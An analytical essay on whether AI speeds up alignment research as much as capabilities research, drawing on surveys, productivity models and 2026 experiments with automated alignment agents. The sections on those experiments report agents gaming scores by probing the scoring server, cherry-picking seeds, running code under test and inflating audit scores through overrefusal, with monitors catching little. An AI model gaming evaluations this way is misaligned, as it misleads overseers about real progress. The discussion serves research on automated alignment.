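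Nobody knows how easily extra code can substitute for other research work, but this hardly affects the estimated gain in research output when researchers produce eight times as much code. If substitution is fairly difficult (an elasticity of 0.5, in economists' terms), people spend less of their time coding as coding gets faster. AI must then have made coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code, and research output rises 2.7 times. If substitution is fairly easy (an elasticity of 2), people spend most of their time coding, so AI need only have made it about 5 times as fast, and research output rises 2.9 times. The two estimates are close because the larger speed-up occurs in the case where extra code is less useful.

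The assumption that coding took half of researchers' time before AI affects the result much more. The same calculation gives 1.9 if the share was 30 percent and 4.3 if it was 70 percent.

The calculation's other weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. AI systems often use more lines than a person would for the same function. If the new code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, useful code has increased by a factor of about 4.4, and research output by a factor of 2.1. If half of the remaining code is also useless, the gain in research output falls to a factor of 1.5. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises the same problem for estimates based on employees' reports, which should account for low-value tasks that people would not otherwise have done. However, the calculation leaves out any help with reading,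 planning or analysis, so the true gain could be above 2.8.

### Computing power as a limit

All of these estimates are of how much researchers get done, whereas METR's figure of 2 is for how fast the models improve, which also depends on computing power. Cotra works backward from the speed of improvement to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers.

Models improve through better algorithms and larger training runs. If models are improving twice as fast and training compute is not growing any faster, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. Cotra assumes 2 to 3 times as fast, to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms requires both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally in a Cobb–Douglas formula, progress grows with the square root of labor, so AI must have multiplied labor by between 4 and 9. Faster progress also uses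 up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labor, which brings her estimate of the multiplier to perhaps 10.

She means that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every day that passes in the outside world, which is worth far more than a team of ten. She calls the estimate very uncertain but notes that it closely matches the 12 from the Slack polls.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The 12 comes from an emoji poll, and the 10 depends heavily on giving labor and computing power equal weight. If labor had a weight of 0.7, the range of 4 to 9 would become 2.7 to 4.8. The 10 is also hard to reconcile with the 2.8 from the code, even allowing for the fact that the code figure is a few months older and counts only help with coding. About 3 to 5 would fit most of the evidence for Anthropic's researchers, but the evidence doesn't rule out a figure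 well outside that range.

If Cotra is right about the role of computing power, how much AI speeds up a research program depends on how many experiments the program needs. Training runs would slow an empirical program much as they slow Anthropic. A theoretical program that needs almost no experiments would get the full benefit of faster labor, if AI can speed up theoretical work at all.

### How the gain changes as a project moves on

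*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* gives an interpretability researcher's unusually specific account of where a safety team's time went. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside neural networks, and this team worked on parameter decomposition, which means splitting a network's parameters into parts that people can understand. The team trained small "toy" networks many times with different settings, studied the charts to see what was going wrong, and then either tried more settings or changed the training method. They had more than twenty training objectives and other variations to test, so the number of combinations was very large.

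Much of this work needed little thought. The researcher expected that a fleet of AI agents could each repeat the loop a few times while people reviewed the most promising results and chose where to look next. Inventing good changes to the training method still seemed too hard for the models of the time, but their mediocre suggestions might give a person the right idea. The researcher forecast that 6 to 12 months of better tools, with no improvement in the underlying models, could make the project 3 to 5 times as fast as it had been a year earlier. Somewhat more capable models, which the researcher still thought safe to use, might make it 10 times as fast.

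Two months later the researcher cut the forecast speedup from the tools to between 1.5x and 2x, because the team had moved from toy networks to real ones. The tools themselves had not fallen short. Training runs now took more than three hours instead of less than one, and the results were harder to interpret, so people had to think hard about which variants to try before starting a run. The researcher still thought the original forecast was right for the earlier stage, but concluded that it had been a mistake to generalize from that stage.

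By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 3 to 5 times requires AI to take over at least 67 to 80 percent of the work, while 1.5 to 2 times requires only 33 to 50 percent. So the share of the project that AI could do fell by nearly half in two months because the project had changed. Another researcher, commenting on the post, agreed that people waste a ridiculous amount of time on the tedious part, but doubted that even this would be easy to hand over. This researcher had already set up experiments to give quick results and expected more from better infrastructure than from agents.

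These are one person's guesses, and more capable agents could shorten the slow stage too. But many projects probably follow this pattern, with quick tests on small systems first and slower tests with less clear results on real systems later. In such a project, the early speed-up is a poor guide to the average speed-up over the remaining work. The error would be worst for a program that needs its largest speed-up at the end.

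### Safety teams and other teams

No one seems to have published a comparison of how much AI speeds up safety teams and other teams in the same company. Chan, Padarath and colleagues pointed out this gap in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* in March 2026 and proposed ways to fill it. Companies could test AI systems separately on safety tasks and capabilities tasks, or ask staff on both kinds of team how much AI helps them. They would learn more from running randomized trials in both kinds of team, but this would take much more effort.

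Since then, companies have released more data, but little of it answers this question. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates computing power. The allocation shows what resources a team gets, but a team with a small share might still be speeding up faster than one with a large share. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion.

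METR's survey incidentally provides the closest thing to a comparison between safety researchers and other groups. METR's own employees, many of whom do safety research, reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group surveyed. METR leans weakly toward the explanation that they estimated more carefully because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the 2025 trial. But they may also do a different mix of tasks, or have fewer chances to switch to the ones where AI helps most.

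## Experiments in which AI agents did alignment research

Most of the figures so far describe people using AI as a tool. In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents did most of the research. These agents, called automated alignment researchers, propose, run and interpret alignment experiments with little human direction. Both experiments included human researchers for comparison, so they come closer than any survey to measuring the multiplier for alignment research, but neither comes very close.

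### A strong student with a weak teacher

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision. People who train an AI system much more capable than themselves will sometimes reward it for wrong answers, because they can't tell that the answers are wrong. Researchers can study a small version of this problem today by letting a weak language model stand in for the people and a stronger one for the more capable system. The strong model is trained on the weak model's labels, some of which are wrong. The result can range from a strong model that copies the weak model's mistakes to one that draws on what it learned in earlier training and performs much better than the weak model. OpenAI's Superalignment team used this setup in an experiment it published before it broke up.

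Researchers score the result by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score),

where the ceiling is what the strong model scores after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60 percent of the test questions right and the ceiling is 80 percent, a student that gets 65 percent has a PGR of 0.25.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two openly available Qwen models, a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The models had to judge which of two chat replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23.

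Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had an isolated computing environment, and they shared a forum, a store of code and a server that returned the PGR of anything they submitted. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. After five more days, the agents had reached a PGR of 0.97, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). This took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000 in model use and computing.

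Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate, and reached 0.68. Another estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example, corrected the labels accordingly, and reached 0.78. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful directions to fail.

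The human baseline was modest because the two people tuned existing methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones and had far more time. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in 112 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its August experiment, their time would have cost $16,800. The agents cost a little more than that and got much further.

### Gaming the score

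The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. Some agents changed their answer to a single test question, resubmitted, and saw from the new PGR which answer was correct. Others trained the same model with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result, and used it to train the next generation. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to pick it, ignoring the teacher. When the task was to judge whether a program was correct, agents simply ran the program.

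Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries. Wen and colleagues found that capping the number of submissions suppressed the gaming only if the cap was extremely strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Because the agents gamed the math and coding tasks so easily, the researchers used only the chat task for the main search and kept the other two for testing whether the methods transferred.

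Even without cheating, unlimited submissions make the 0.97 hard to interpret, because the agents were in effect tuning their methods on the test. The transfer results are more informative. The best method reached 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the best human-tuned result on coding. The runner-up reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse at coding. It relied on the student's own guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

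The researchers also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account of the experiment calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as the label-correcting method, which had scored 0.78. That method needs to know which of two replies the untrained model prefers, and on production data those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked for the preferences in the wrong way, by making the model answer with a single letter before reasoning about the question. They may be right, and one failed attempt is weak evidence that such methods can't transfer, though it was the experiment's only test on a model that people actually use.

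### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen and colleagues reported a broader test. They picked ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, they chose a small open model (two to seven billion parameters) that exhibited it and assigned five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to fix the failure.

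The agents could change almost anything about how the model was trained, including the objective, the data and the model's internal activations. They could not use data from the benchmarks or copy answers from Claude or any larger model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, and the search ended after 48 hours or when the agents stopped making progress. Before each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and monitoring models compared the paper with the code. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they could no longer work out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time.

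Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result each method closed on three to five benchmarks, then combined these shares using a geometric mean. A geometric mean multiplies the numbers before taking a root, so a method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, math or instruction-following.

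Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In almost every case, it also did better in audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI model talks to another over several turns and tries to provoke the bad behavior. The gains held when the researchers applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

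The methods generalized only because the agents had to do well on several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues scored a team of agents on a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text that a model processes), the team's best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2 percent of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third.

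Several benchmarks together are still an imperfect guide. For two of the failures, the researchers audited methods from different points in the ranking. On deception, scored from 1 to 10 with lower being safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The winning method therefore seems to have made the model no more honest than the middle one did, though these small models may have reached the limit of what half an hour of training can do. The methods also reduced instruction-following in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The check for lost capability missed this because it had so few test questions that it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

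### The agents and the human researchers

For the human comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents searched for 6.4 hours on average before overtaking it.

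On deception, Anthropic says that the agents' best method did 20 percent better than the best human idea. The two methods shared a core mechanism, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would have answered without any. The agents' lead was much larger on average. They closed an average of 85 percent of the gap over several runs, while all the ideas from six human researchers closed an average of 20 percent.

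The experiment compared the researchers' first drafts, which they could not test and revise, with the best of about 150 methods from the agents. Choosing the highest of that many noisy scores also favors methods that scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and say they do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

In a more convincing test of the human ideas, the researchers started 30 new runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the ideas made no difference. Jack Clark had written in Import AI (2026) that proposing research directions was the only meaningful role a person played in the April experiment. Once people have chosen the problem and how to score it, the agents may not need people even for that. But the agents did depend on earlier human work. All of them had read a survey of the published literature, and 98 percent of their methods for sycophancy built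 on one published technique. People had also chosen the failures to work on and checked each benchmark by reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses.

### Training a production model

The August study also included a test much closer to real use. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) would count this as direct alignment work, which makes a particular system more aligned, rather than research, which produces knowledge that others can use.

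This is far better than the half a point in April, and suggests that the earlier failure did not reflect a general barrier. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of Petri audit that produced the 65 percent, and Anthropic's training has to deal with far more than ten failures.

In two further runs, on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents often raised the audit score by making the model refuse harmless requests. The researchers rejected those attempts. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best rejected attempt scored 48, compared with 22 for the best accepted one.

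Chen and colleagues give several other limits. They did not check whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which production models undergo. Some failures have no benchmark because they are too rare or too new. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make every attempt slow to test. If each attempt took a day, five agents could try only ten methods in 48 hours instead of about 150. Chen, Wen and Kirchner titled an earlier version of the study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title drops "reliably" and covers only "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better.

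### The same model on open-ended questions

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when people gave it a question but no benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent running Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus credit for renting GPUs. The researchers who wrote each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

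One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other was how a model for tables of data could detect that the kind of data had changed. The agents surveyed the literature and handled all the engineering, including repairing broken GPU setups and running hundreds of experiments. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

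The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the ones the authors had started with. When those ideas ran into difficulty, the agents dropped them after small, weak tests and fell back on less interesting claims. In the persona project, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

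The agents did have a score of sorts, since they could ask AI reviewers for a verdict on a draft. These reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. So having a score to improve isn't enough. In the August experiment, an agent could change one detail of its method and soon learn whether the score had gone up. When a whole paper is rejected, an agent learns that something is wrong but little about which change would help.

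This evidence is thin, because there were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, but they could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. Before the experiment, twelve of their collaborators estimated the chance of at least a "weak accept", with a median of 30 percent, so failure on both papers is not very surprising.

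### Choosing what to measure

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested whether an agent can also build a good benchmark for AI research agents. An agent running Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, designed the benchmark. Other models attempted it, and the agent revised it over ten rounds to make it harder. An AI judge rejected versions that were invalid or impossible to solve.

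Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the benchmark the agent built alone, which leaves almost no room to measure improvement. It scored 83 when a person gave the agent a one-sentence aim, to test whether models can tell if a reply to a peer reviewer answers the criticism. It scored 66 when the person wrote detailed instructions and selected the source material. A benchmark about avoiding research ideas that had already failed showed a smaller difference, with scores of 91 and 84.

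Human advice also helped partway through. On a third benchmark, about finding bugs that silently spoil a training run, the agent had stopped making progress by the fifth round. The researchers then continued the work in two branches, one of which received three instructions from a person about how to build the tasks. Muse Spark itself scored 64 on the benchmark from that branch and 88 on the one from the other branch.

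Li and colleagues conclude that people still play a pivotal role, especially in producing ideas. These effect sizes are rough, since each condition was run only once and the agent that worked alone chose its own subject. The detailed instructions also came with source material, so it isn't clear which of the two made the difference. The conclusion is still plausible, and it is consistent with the August finding that human ideas added nothing, because in August people had already decided what to measure and the agents only had to find a way to improve it.

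There is at least one example on the other side. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact tracks its own agents' research, and *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which the agents reached the maximum score on their metric almost immediately. They spent the rest of their time designing new metrics and improving on those, and eventually produced a correct and useful result. The team had not planned this, and one lucky run isn't enough to tell how often it would happen.

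In another of the team's runs, a researcher who knew the task well missed that an agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric. Cheating may well have been missed in the August experiment too, where a monitoring model found it in only 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those 39, the agent had rerun an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Li and colleagues asked leading models to find the cheating steps, most of them planted, in 169 long research transcripts. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed steps and false accusations, though finding the exact step is harder than noticing that an agent cheated at all.

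### What the multiplier might be

In both Anthropic experiments, people had built a score before the agents began, and the agents could check their progress against it easily and often. Carlsmith calls this kind of problem "number-go-up". *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) lists several more in alignment, such as auditing games, in which researchers look for a flaw that someone has hidden in a model, and making models resist jailbreaks. Much other alignment work has no such score, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people would miss more of the agents' errors in that work.

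Neither experiment measured the multiplier, even for scored work. Calculating it for April would require knowing how long the two researchers would have taken to get from 0.23 to 0.97, which took the agents five days. The agents were 14 times as fast if the researchers would have needed ten more weeks, but only about 3 times as fast if they would have needed two. If the goal was a method that improves a production model, the agents made no measurable progress in those five days.

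In the August figures, the agents' advantage over people is much smaller in time than in cost. The agents took 6.4 hours to overtake ideas that people had up to eight hours to write, although the agents also implemented and tested theirs in that time. Claude cost about $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, excluding GPUs. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200. For that money, a laboratory could run teams of agents on nine problems at once, if it had enough GPUs and good benchmarks for all nine.

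A multiplier of 10 for this kind of search is therefore believable. The multiplier for a whole research program would be lower, because people would still choose the problems, build the benchmarks and decide what the results mean. By Amdahl's law, it would be lower still if search made up a smaller share of the program's work. Nobody has measured that share, and it is probably small for agent foundations.

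In a direct measurement, human researchers would have the same 48 hours, GPUs and scoring server as the agents, and could revise their ideas. The measurement would then compare how well the humans' and agents' methods worked on a production model.

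## Whether alignment research speeds up as much as capabilities research

AI agents that can search for better alignment methods can also search for better ways to train AI, which brings transformative AI closer. An alignment program could therefore become several times faster and still get less done before transformative AI arrives than if AI had never helped with any research.

### How AI help moves the deadline

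Suppose capabilities research would take C more years to reach transformative AI without AI help. If AI makes that research k times as fast, it takes C/k years. In that time, an alignment program that AI makes m times as fast does work that would take it mC/k years without AI help. If AI helped neither field, the program would do C years of work before transformative AI arrived.

With C = 4 and k = 2, the last stretch takes two calendar years. If m is also 2, the alignment program gets four years of progress, the same as without AI help. If m is 3, it gets six. If m is 1.5, it gets only three, one year less than without AI help, even though its researchers are working 50 percent faster. A k of about 2 is realistic for at least one company, given METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving, but nobody has a matching figure for m.

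In the earlier model, the arrival date T was an input that already included AI's effect on capabilities research. In that model's terms, B is two years for the program with m = 2, but transformative AI also arrives two years sooner, so the two effects cancel.

In the four-date example, AI help raised an 18-year program's chance of finishing in time from 50 to 75 percent, because the program did 14 years of work in the last four calendar years. If AI sped up capabilities research by the same factors, that research also did 14 years of work in those four years. Without AI help in either field, transformative AI would then have arrived ten years later in every case, after 15, 20, 30 or 40 years, and the program would have finished in time in three cases out of four, which is also 75 percent. Under that assumption, AI help to both fields left the program's chance of finishing in time unchanged.

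Both calculations are right, but for different questions. Someone choosing what to work on can't remove AI's effect on capabilities research, so they should start from a forecast of T that includes it and then add B. Someone asking whether automating research is good for alignment overall needs the ratio of m to k. It would be a mistake to extrapolate T from the pace of progress before AI helped and then add B, because that counts AI's help to alignment research but not to capabilities research.

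The multipliers also change over time, so it matters which one rises first. Suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast for the whole of the last stretch, while m is 2 for the first half of the capabilities work and 10 for the second. Alignment gets 0.4 years of progress in the first half and 2 in the second, for a total of 2.4. If instead m is 10 throughout and k is 2 for the first half and 10 for the second, alignment gets 10 years in the first half and 2 in the second, for a total of 12. Both kinds of research end up ten times as fast in either case, but alignment makes five times as much progress if its multiplier rises first.

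### A forecast for ten research areas

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to predict which will come first. Its author chose five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, and scored each from 1 to 10 on seven factors that might make an area easier for AI to speed up. Before scoring each area, the author skimmed papers and AI-written reports on its day-to-day work. The author then averaged these scores with scores from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving the human scores somewhat more weight.

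The two factors with the most weight, 2.5 each, were how clearly researchers can tell success from failure and how little the area depends on computing power. Reliance on engineering rather than insight had a weight of 1.5, and short tasks had 1. Companies' economic incentive to automate the area had a weight of 0.5, the risk that misaligned AI systems would sabotage the work had 0.4, and the amount of data available for training had 0.2.

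The safety areas averaged 5.21 and the capabilities areas 6.45, so the author predicted that most capabilities research would become ten times as fast before most safety research did. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. The table gives the published totals and the totals with either of the two most heavily weighted factors left out.

| Research area | Published score | Without the computing-power factor | Without the clear-success factor |
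|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5.53 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks people find hard to judge) | 4.76 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| AI control (using AI safely even if it is misaligned) | 5.78 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| **Safety average** | **5.21** | **4.0** | **5.9** |
| Pretraining algorithms | 5.37 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
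| Post-training methods | 6.21 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Data generation | 6.22 | 7.2 | 6.3 |
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model work as an agent) | 7.35 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Training and inference efficiency | 7.09 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| **Capabilities average** | **6.45** | **7.3** | **6.0** |

Alignment theory gets most of its score from needing almost no computing power, for which it has a perfect 10. Without that factor, its score falls to about 1.6. The weighted sum overrates alignment theory because it lets low computing needs make up for the lack of any clear test of success. A theorist who can't tell a good definition from a bad one gains little from not needing GPUs. A weighted geometric mean, which drops sharply when any important factor scores very low, would put alignment theory at 2.7 even with the computing-power factor included.

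The prediction for the two groups depends almost entirely on the factor for clear success. Without it, the averages are 5.9 and 6.0, which is a tie given how rough the scores are. The gap would also close if the factor for computing power had a weight of about 5.5, more than twice what the author gave it. So the forecast depends on whether clear measures of success help capabilities research more than scarce computing power holds it back. The scores also don't measure how large the difference would be, because a gap of 1.24 points can't be converted into a ratio of m to k.

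#### Do long tasks slow capabilities research more?

One commenter thought the forecast had misjudged task length, on which the two groups of areas scored almost the same. Most capabilities researchers have to measure how capable a system is. Once AI can do most tasks that take a week, the obvious way to test a new version is to give it harder tasks that take even longer, so each result arrives slowly. Researchers would then have to speed up these tests or find a faster substitute.

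The commenter allowed two exceptions. People working on efficiency try to lower the cost of the same capability, so they don't need to measure new capabilities. People working on pretraining can already use how well the model predicts text as a good substitute. For safety, the natural long test would be to give an AI system enough power to take over and see whether it does. Nobody would run that test, so safety researchers have always relied on substitutes, many of which are quick.

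The author was willing to defer to the commenter on this, but asked whether the argument applied to every area of capabilities research. On reflection, the commenter said it depended more on how clearly researchers can measure success than on how long their tasks are. In the forecast, if post-training, data generation and agent scaffolding scored as low as interpretability on clear success, the capabilities average would fall from 6.45 to about 5.9, still well above the safety average.

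Long tasks can hold back safety research too, if some alignment failures appear only after an agent has worked for days.

Another commenter pointed out that the forecast assumes capabilities research needs less taste and creativity than safety research. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from new ideas as well as careful engineering. The author agreed that the forecast would be much less relevant if people reached general AI by a route other than today's language models. In that case, capabilities research might need as much insight as alignment theory, at least for a while.

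### Scarce computing power

The best reason to expect m to exceed k is that capabilities researchers need huge amounts of computing power to test their ideas, and AI labor can't quickly increase the supply of chips. In the simple formula Cotra used, labor and computing power matter equally, and progress grows with the square root of each. If AI multiplies labor by 9 and the supply of chips stays the same, capabilities research becomes 3 times as fast. An alignment program that does only theory and runs no experiments would become 9 times as fast if AI also multiplied its labor by 9. With C = 4, that program would get 12 years of progress before transformative AI arrives.

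AI will probably speed up theorists less than capabilities researchers, but under this formula the program can still break even. If AI makes capabilities researchers 9 times as productive, it needs to make the program's researchers only 3 times as productive. By Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 3 requires AI to take over at least two thirds of the theoretical work. That may still be too much to expect, but it is much less than the almost nine tenths that a speed-up of 9 would require.

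Capabilities research might be held back even more than this. Tom's Hardware describes a dispute between Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, and the research group Epoch AI about whether AI can keep improving rapidly through better software alone. Davidson thinks limited computing power might not slow this improvement until its late stages. Epoch AI replies that if computing power and labor can't easily replace each other in research, the improvement stalls once computing power runs out.

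The version of the formula with difficult substitution (an elasticity of 0.5, as in the coding example above) illustrates Epoch AI's position. With a fixed supply of chips, k would be 1.8 when AI multiplies labor by 9, and would stay below 2 however much labor AI supplied. An alignment program that needs few chips would then come out ahead if it at least doubled its speed. If Davidson is right, k could become very large, and a theoretical program would need a similarly large m to keep up.

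Some of the progress toward transformative AI also comes from larger training runs, which depend on how fast companies can build data centers. If half of progress comes from larger runs and half from better algorithms, AI that doubles the speed of algorithmic progress gives a k of only 1.5. The dependence on data centers keeps k down for as long as AI can't do much to speed up construction or chipmaking.

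Some safety research does need a lot of computing power, though. Anthropic's interpretability researchers wrote in 2024 that finding all the features (the concepts a network represents internally) in one of the company's models would take much more computing power than training the model had. Interpretability nevertheless scored 7.88 out of 10 in the forecast for needing little computing power. Dickens pointed out a related tension in the companies' plans. Anthropic has argued that it must build frontier systems to do safety research on them. If so, alignment research also needs large experiments and loses much of its advantage over capabilities research.

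Theoretical alignment research may avoid the shortage of computing power for experiments, but once AI systems do the research, it may still have to compete for the computing power that runs them. Human theorists can work without GPUs, but the hardware that runs a thousand AI mathematicians could instead run a thousand AI engineers.

### Clear scores and commercial incentives

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) gives the main case for expecting AI to speed up capabilities research (k) more than alignment research (m). Capabilities researchers can score code, mathematics and reasoning automatically, and companies can train AI systems directly on those scores. On one well-known coding benchmark, the best models' scores rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to more than 85 percent by early 2026. Most of what people want from an aligned system, such as not deceiving anyone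 or seeking power, is much harder to define and score.

It is also hard for a model to fake capability, because it has to solve the problem to score well. But a model that recognizes an alignment test can behave well just during the test, so a rising score might reflect better alignment or only better recognition of tests. Lermen adds that alignment researchers have to settle conceptual questions that capabilities researchers can ignore, such as what an AI should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

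The August experiment weakens this argument as it applies to one kind of alignment work. Anthropic's agents made real progress on deception and nine other failures once people had built several benchmarks for each. Alignment researchers can therefore close some of the gap by building more benchmarks, as the forecast also recommends. But people have to build new ones for each new problem, while capabilities researchers can always fall back on whether customers will pay for the result, a test nobody has to design.

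Commercial incentives also mostly favor capabilities research. In the forecast's scores for economic incentive, every capabilities area was above 8.7 and no safety area was above 5.4. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), industry insiders said the race between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety.

There are exceptions, because customers want some kinds of alignment. A company that solves prompt injection can sell agents that read strangers' emails safely, and one that finds a reliable way to supervise AI on difficult work can sell better AI for that work. In these areas, alignment and capabilities research are hard to tell apart. Companies also have a strong reason to give their AI systems good research judgment, since capabilities research needs it, and some of that judgment should carry over to alignment. Commercial demand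 may therefore keep m close to k for alignment work that improves products, but it helps agent foundations much less because that work has no customers.

### How companies divide AI labor

How much AI speeds up alignment research depends on how much AI labor the research gets and how good that labor is. Dickens expects it to get little, because companies assign so few of their human researchers to alignment. He expects companies to reply that today's systems are far from dangerous, and that the balance will change once systems are nearly dangerous and pushing ahead becomes too risky. He would find this more believable if they weren't already behaving recklessly, and he argues that a company planning to put safety first later should prove it by doing so now.

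One argument is that giving alignment research a constant 5 percent of computing power might be enough, because that share will support far more work as AI improves. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose computing power doubles every six months. After 18 months, a constant 5 percent share provides eight times as much computing power as it did at the start.

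But resources for capabilities research grow eightfold too. If both kinds of research turn resources into progress in the same way, a constant share keeps m equal to k, and alignment gets the same C years it would have had without AI. That is enough if the program needs no more than C years of work. The commenter who made the argument said only that 5 percent might suffice, depending on how hard alignment is compared with capabilities. Dickens agreed that it might but thought it probably wouldn't.

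The commenter was also optimistic because alignment might have a solution that keeps working as systems improve. Alignment researchers would then need to find it only once, whereas capabilities researchers must keep finding better algorithms. This would make the required work, W, finite, as in the model, but W could still be large.

#### How much goes to safety now

The commenter's 5 percent was only an example, but it is close to the only current figure available. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate for the week of July 13 to 20. AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of the company's research compute that week. Anthropic published these numbers among its measurements of the pace of AI development, and says it would expect them to change if companies agreed to slow down together.

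The 6 percent is a share of research computing power, so safety's share of the company's total computing power, including what its products use, must be smaller. The figure also covers one week at one company that presents itself as unusually concerned about safety. It doesn't show how much of the AI-driven research was about safety, which would be the most useful number for estimating m. No company seems to have published a recent figure for the share of its research staff who work on safety.

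Figures like this depend heavily on what counts as safety. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) say the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to show exactly which work improves capabilities. They would rather label some harmless work as capabilities than let capabilities work pass as safety. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports a much larger number, but it measures the compute used to monitor AI systems as they run, and this monitoring produces little new knowledge about how to align them. The number suggests that a company will spend a good deal of compute on safety measures that let it keep using its systems.

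#### What a larger share would buy

Suppose an alignment program needs ten years of work, and capabilities research has four years of work left. A constant share gives the program only four years of progress, so m has to be 2.5 times k for it to finish in time. Gan assumes that capabilities progress grows with the square root of computing power. If safety progress did too, safety's share of research computing power would have to rise from 6 percent to about 29 percent, with the increase taken entirely from capabilities research. If progress in both fields were proportional to computing power, 14 percent would be enough.

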